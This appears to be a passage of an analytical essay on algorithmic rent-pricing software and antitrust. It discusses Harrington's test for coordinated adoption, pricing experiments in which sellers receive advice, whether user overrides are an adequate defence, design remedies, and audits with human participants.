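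Harrington's test follows from this. The table applies his formulas to the same example.

| Share of firms using the software | Users' average price, independent adoption | Users' average price, coordinated adoption | Non-users' price, coordinated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| 50% | 40 | 46.8 | 41.0 |
| All | 40 | 60 | – |

If firms adopted the software independently, the average price that users charge should not depend on how many firms use it. If they coordinated, that average should rise with the number of users, and users should charge more than non-users. An economist could look for signs of coordination like these in rents or room rates and offer them to a court as a plus factor.

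The software still changes prices when firms adopt it independently. If every firm uses it and demand rises to 150, the supplier's algorithm will set a price of 55, whereas firms that tracked demand themselves would charge 50. If demand falls to 90, the algorithm will set a price of 25 instead of 30. Customers pay more in busy periods and less in quiet ones, but the average stays at 40. A researcher who looked only at busy periods could easily mistake the higher prices for coordination.

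Harrington also describes how a supplier could get competitors to coordinate on adopting its software without any secret meeting. It could offer the software only if enough competitors buy it, or charge each customer less as more of them sign up. Even if the advice were nominally optional, the supplier could then check whether customers charge the recommended prices and cancel the subscriptions of those who don't.

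The test assumes that every firm with the software charges what it recommends, but the experiments cast doubt on this. In Normann and colleagues' experiment, most sellers who could sign up for collusive advice did so, but they overrode so much of it that prices fell. If landlords coordinated their adoption of the software and then behaved like those sellers, the test could miss the coordination.

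The other assumption is that firms know what the software is worth to them. In the example, a landlord who adopts the software when her neighbours do will see her profit rise from 3,200 to 3,600. She will probably credit the software, because she can't see the 4,050 she would have earned if they had adopted it and she hadn't. Hanaki and colleagues found that people overpaid for stock forecasts even when they could see how much the advice had helped. If landlords make the same mistake, a supplier could profit from recommending collusive rents to customers who never coordinated, and the test would wrongly indicate that they had.

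Ordinary differences between markets could also produce the pattern Harrington would look for. Calder-Wang and Kim found that pattern in rents, but unusually high local costs could explain it.

### Is "users can override it" a good defence?

RealPage argues that its customers have always had complete discretion over their rents and that they depart from its recommendations "a significant percentage of the time". It adds that each customer can adjust more than 100 settings, that the software recommends decreases as well as increases, and that no customer can see another's data. It also points out that New York's attorney general investigated the software and closed the case without action.

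Discretion is relevant to whether there was an agreement. A landlord who considers each recommendation and often rejects it looks less like a member of a cartel than one who has promised to accept them all. Similarly, the law firm Paul, Weiss warns in *Practical Takeaways from the DOJ's Algorithmic Pricing Settlement* that software adds to the legal risk if it applies its prices without letting the user override them.

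But tenants may pay more even when landlords are free to reject the recommended rents. Biased advice lowered output in Rebholz and colleagues' quantity experiment even though firms followed it only loosely, and a short text that sellers could ignore raised prices in Hillenbrand and colleagues' market.

Overrides don't even protect the customers of the firms that override. In the example from Harrington's model, suppose half the firms charge the recommended 60, while the other half ignore the advice and charge whatever earns them the most. Firms that ignore it will charge about 43, up from 40, because their rivals have become more expensive. The average price rises from 40 to about 51, although only half the firms followed the recommendation. (The firms that followed it earn slightly less than before, so they may not do so for long.)

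In the laboratory price games, by contrast, a single override could undo the whole effect because every buyer went to the cheapest seller. Apartments are more like the products in Harrington's model, so overrides probably protect renters less than they protected buyers in the experiments.

A supplier that cites managers' overrides as evidence of competition should show how those overrides changed prices. For example, if managers reject 15% of recommendations, that is some evidence of competition if they usually charge less than the recommended price, but not if they usually charge more.

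### Does common advice mean collusion?

The Department of Justice argues that landlords who use the same model, which draws on confidential data, no longer set rents independently, and that rules in the software pushed rents above the competitive level. Legislators have practical reasons to go further and ban such software. Tenants can rarely prove what landlords understood about one another. A landlord can also check whether her software uses prohibited data much more easily than she can predict how a court will interpret her intentions.

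The experiments, though, weigh against a general presumption that common advice means collusion. RecSoft, one of Hunold and Werner's two collusive algorithms, lowered prices, and so did the collusive advice in Normann and colleagues' experiment. Real software can also lower prices by responding faster to weak demand, as Calder-Wang and Kim estimate it did in Seattle in 2009.

These results don't help a defendant who agreed to fix prices, since American law prohibits such agreements whether or not they succeed. They matter when the only evidence is that competitors used the same software. They offer limited reassurance about rental markets, because prices in the laboratory fell when sellers undercut each other, and a landlord has less to gain by undercutting than those sellers did.

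The effect on prices also depends on how much of the market uses the software. RealPage says its software covers only a very small fraction of apartments in New York State and in any one city. If that is right, even coordinated adoption would have little effect. In the table above, users charge only 41.1 instead of 40 when 10% of firms have adopted. But about a quarter of the buildings in Calder-Wang and Kim's data used pricing software by 2019, so the effect may differ a good deal between cities.

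Marty and Warin mention a blunt remedy: banning competitors from using the same pricing service. Harrington calls such a ban "extreme and unjustified by the existing evidence". The experiments partly support him, because they show that shared advice can have opposite effects under different rules. They also suggest that regulators should examine those rules, not just count a service's customers.

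### What designers can change

Giving each customer a different recommendation does not necessarily prevent advisory software from weakening competition. The software can still coordinate rivals if it factors the others' profits into each recommendation. In Rebholz and colleagues' quantity experiment, biased individualized advice reduced output, and in their price experiment, shared advice had, if anything, less influence than individualized advice. The RealPage settlement addresses this risk by limiting the use of the same borrowed data or artificial demand curve for competing buildings in one area. The evidence is limited, however, because nobody has tested individualized collusive advice in a repeated price game or shared collusive advice in a quantity game.

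The software's recommendation after a rival cuts its price is more revealing. Suppose one of the three sellers in Hunold and Werner's market charged 9 while the other two charged 10. If a seller who had charged 10 expects both rivals to keep their prices, she earns the most by charging 8, which brings in 240. RecTheory recommends 1, which would bring in 30. Software designed only to help her win customers would have no reason to recommend giving up 210, so the recommendation makes sense only as a punishment meant to change what rivals do later.

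A supplier that wants to avoid collusion can therefore base each recommendation on the customer's best response to rivals' prices, and not use rules that punish a price cut and then return everyone to a high price. An outside examiner can check this by feeding the software a rival's price cut. But the check would miss some collusive rules. The algorithm in Normann and Sternberg's experiment was fairly forgiving and still raised prices. The check could also flag rules that aren't collusive, since a hotel with 30 empty rooms tonight may have good reason to cut its rates sharply.

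A tool's defaults deserve as much attention as its pricing formula. In Garcia and colleagues' model of hotel managers, copying a recommendation takes far less effort than working out another price, so managers will often not use a right to override. Designers could make entering a different price as quick as accepting the recommended one, and show the information a manager needs to choose it. The settlement requires each landlord to set her own limits for automatic acceptance, which seems sensible because Normann and colleagues' algorithm held prices at the monopoly level whenever both sellers delegated to it.

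Dietvorst and colleagues found that people use an algorithm's forecasts more readily when they can adjust them, so a rule that protects overrides may have the drawback of increasing the number of competitors who use the same pricing tool. Automatic pricing also benefits hotels that would otherwise leave prices unchanged for weeks. None of the market experiments randomly varied the default or the effort of overriding it, so the size of these effects is unknown.

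Customers should also know what the software maximizes. A host whose tool maximizes revenue needs to correct for her costs, and one whose tool maximizes the joint profit of all its users may be giving up profit for her rivals' benefit. Participants who received biased advice in the quantity experiment didn't know about the bias, so they had little chance of correcting for it.

Disclosure can also help sellers collude, however. If every landlord in a city reads that the software maximizes their joint profit, each learns what the others have been advised to do and why. Hunold and Werner told all their sellers this, and first-round prices rose. After the Eturas ruling, a European firm that read such a notice and kept using the software without objecting might also find it harder to deny that it was part of a concerted practice. The best way to get the benefit of disclosure without this risk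 is probably to prohibit joint-profit objectives for competing customers and require suppliers to disclose the objective they do use. We don't yet know whether disclosure changes prices, because no experiment has kept the recommendations the same and varied only what sellers knew about the objective.

### Audits with human users

Marty and Warin discuss proposals to make companies hand over their algorithms for inspection. They warn that reading the code may not be enough, because software can learn collusive strategies that nobody programmed. They suggest that regulators may need to test algorithms in simulations.

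Simulations leave out the people who decide whether to accept the advice, which can make software look more harmful than it is. Two copies of Werner's algorithm kept prices close to the monopoly level, but when Normann and colleagues gave people the same algorithm as an adviser, prices ended up lower than without the advice.

A simulation can also miss real harm. Participants who received collusive advice in the quantity experiment followed it only partly, and their output ended below the equilibrium. If an auditor had tested the same advice on three simulated firms that always obeyed it, the firms would have alternated between producing nothing and producing so much that the price fell to zero, as firms that always obey the equilibrium advice do. The auditor would probably have concluded that the software was useless to a cartel.

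An audit should include markets of paid participants who can accept, change or ignore the advice. It could compare markets where no seller has the software, one seller has it, all sellers receive its advice, or all sellers delegate their decisions to it. The main outcome should be what buyers pay, since acceptance rates can be high or low for reasons unrelated to harm. Sellers also need enough rounds to learn, because advice often raised prices at first and lowered them later.

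Such an audit is feasible. It would need about 63 independent markets in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a price change of half a standard deviation. With three sellers per market and four versions, that is roughly 750 people, fewer than the 966 who took part in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment.

Unlike paid participants, property managers have full buildings, bosses and other work to do. A supplier could therefore supplement the audit by adding small random amounts, positive or negative, to the recommendations it gives real customers. If rents rise where the random amount is positive, the advice is affecting them, however often managers override it. This test would measure the influence of the advice much better than an acceptance rate, but it wouldn't show whether the landlords had agreed to anything.
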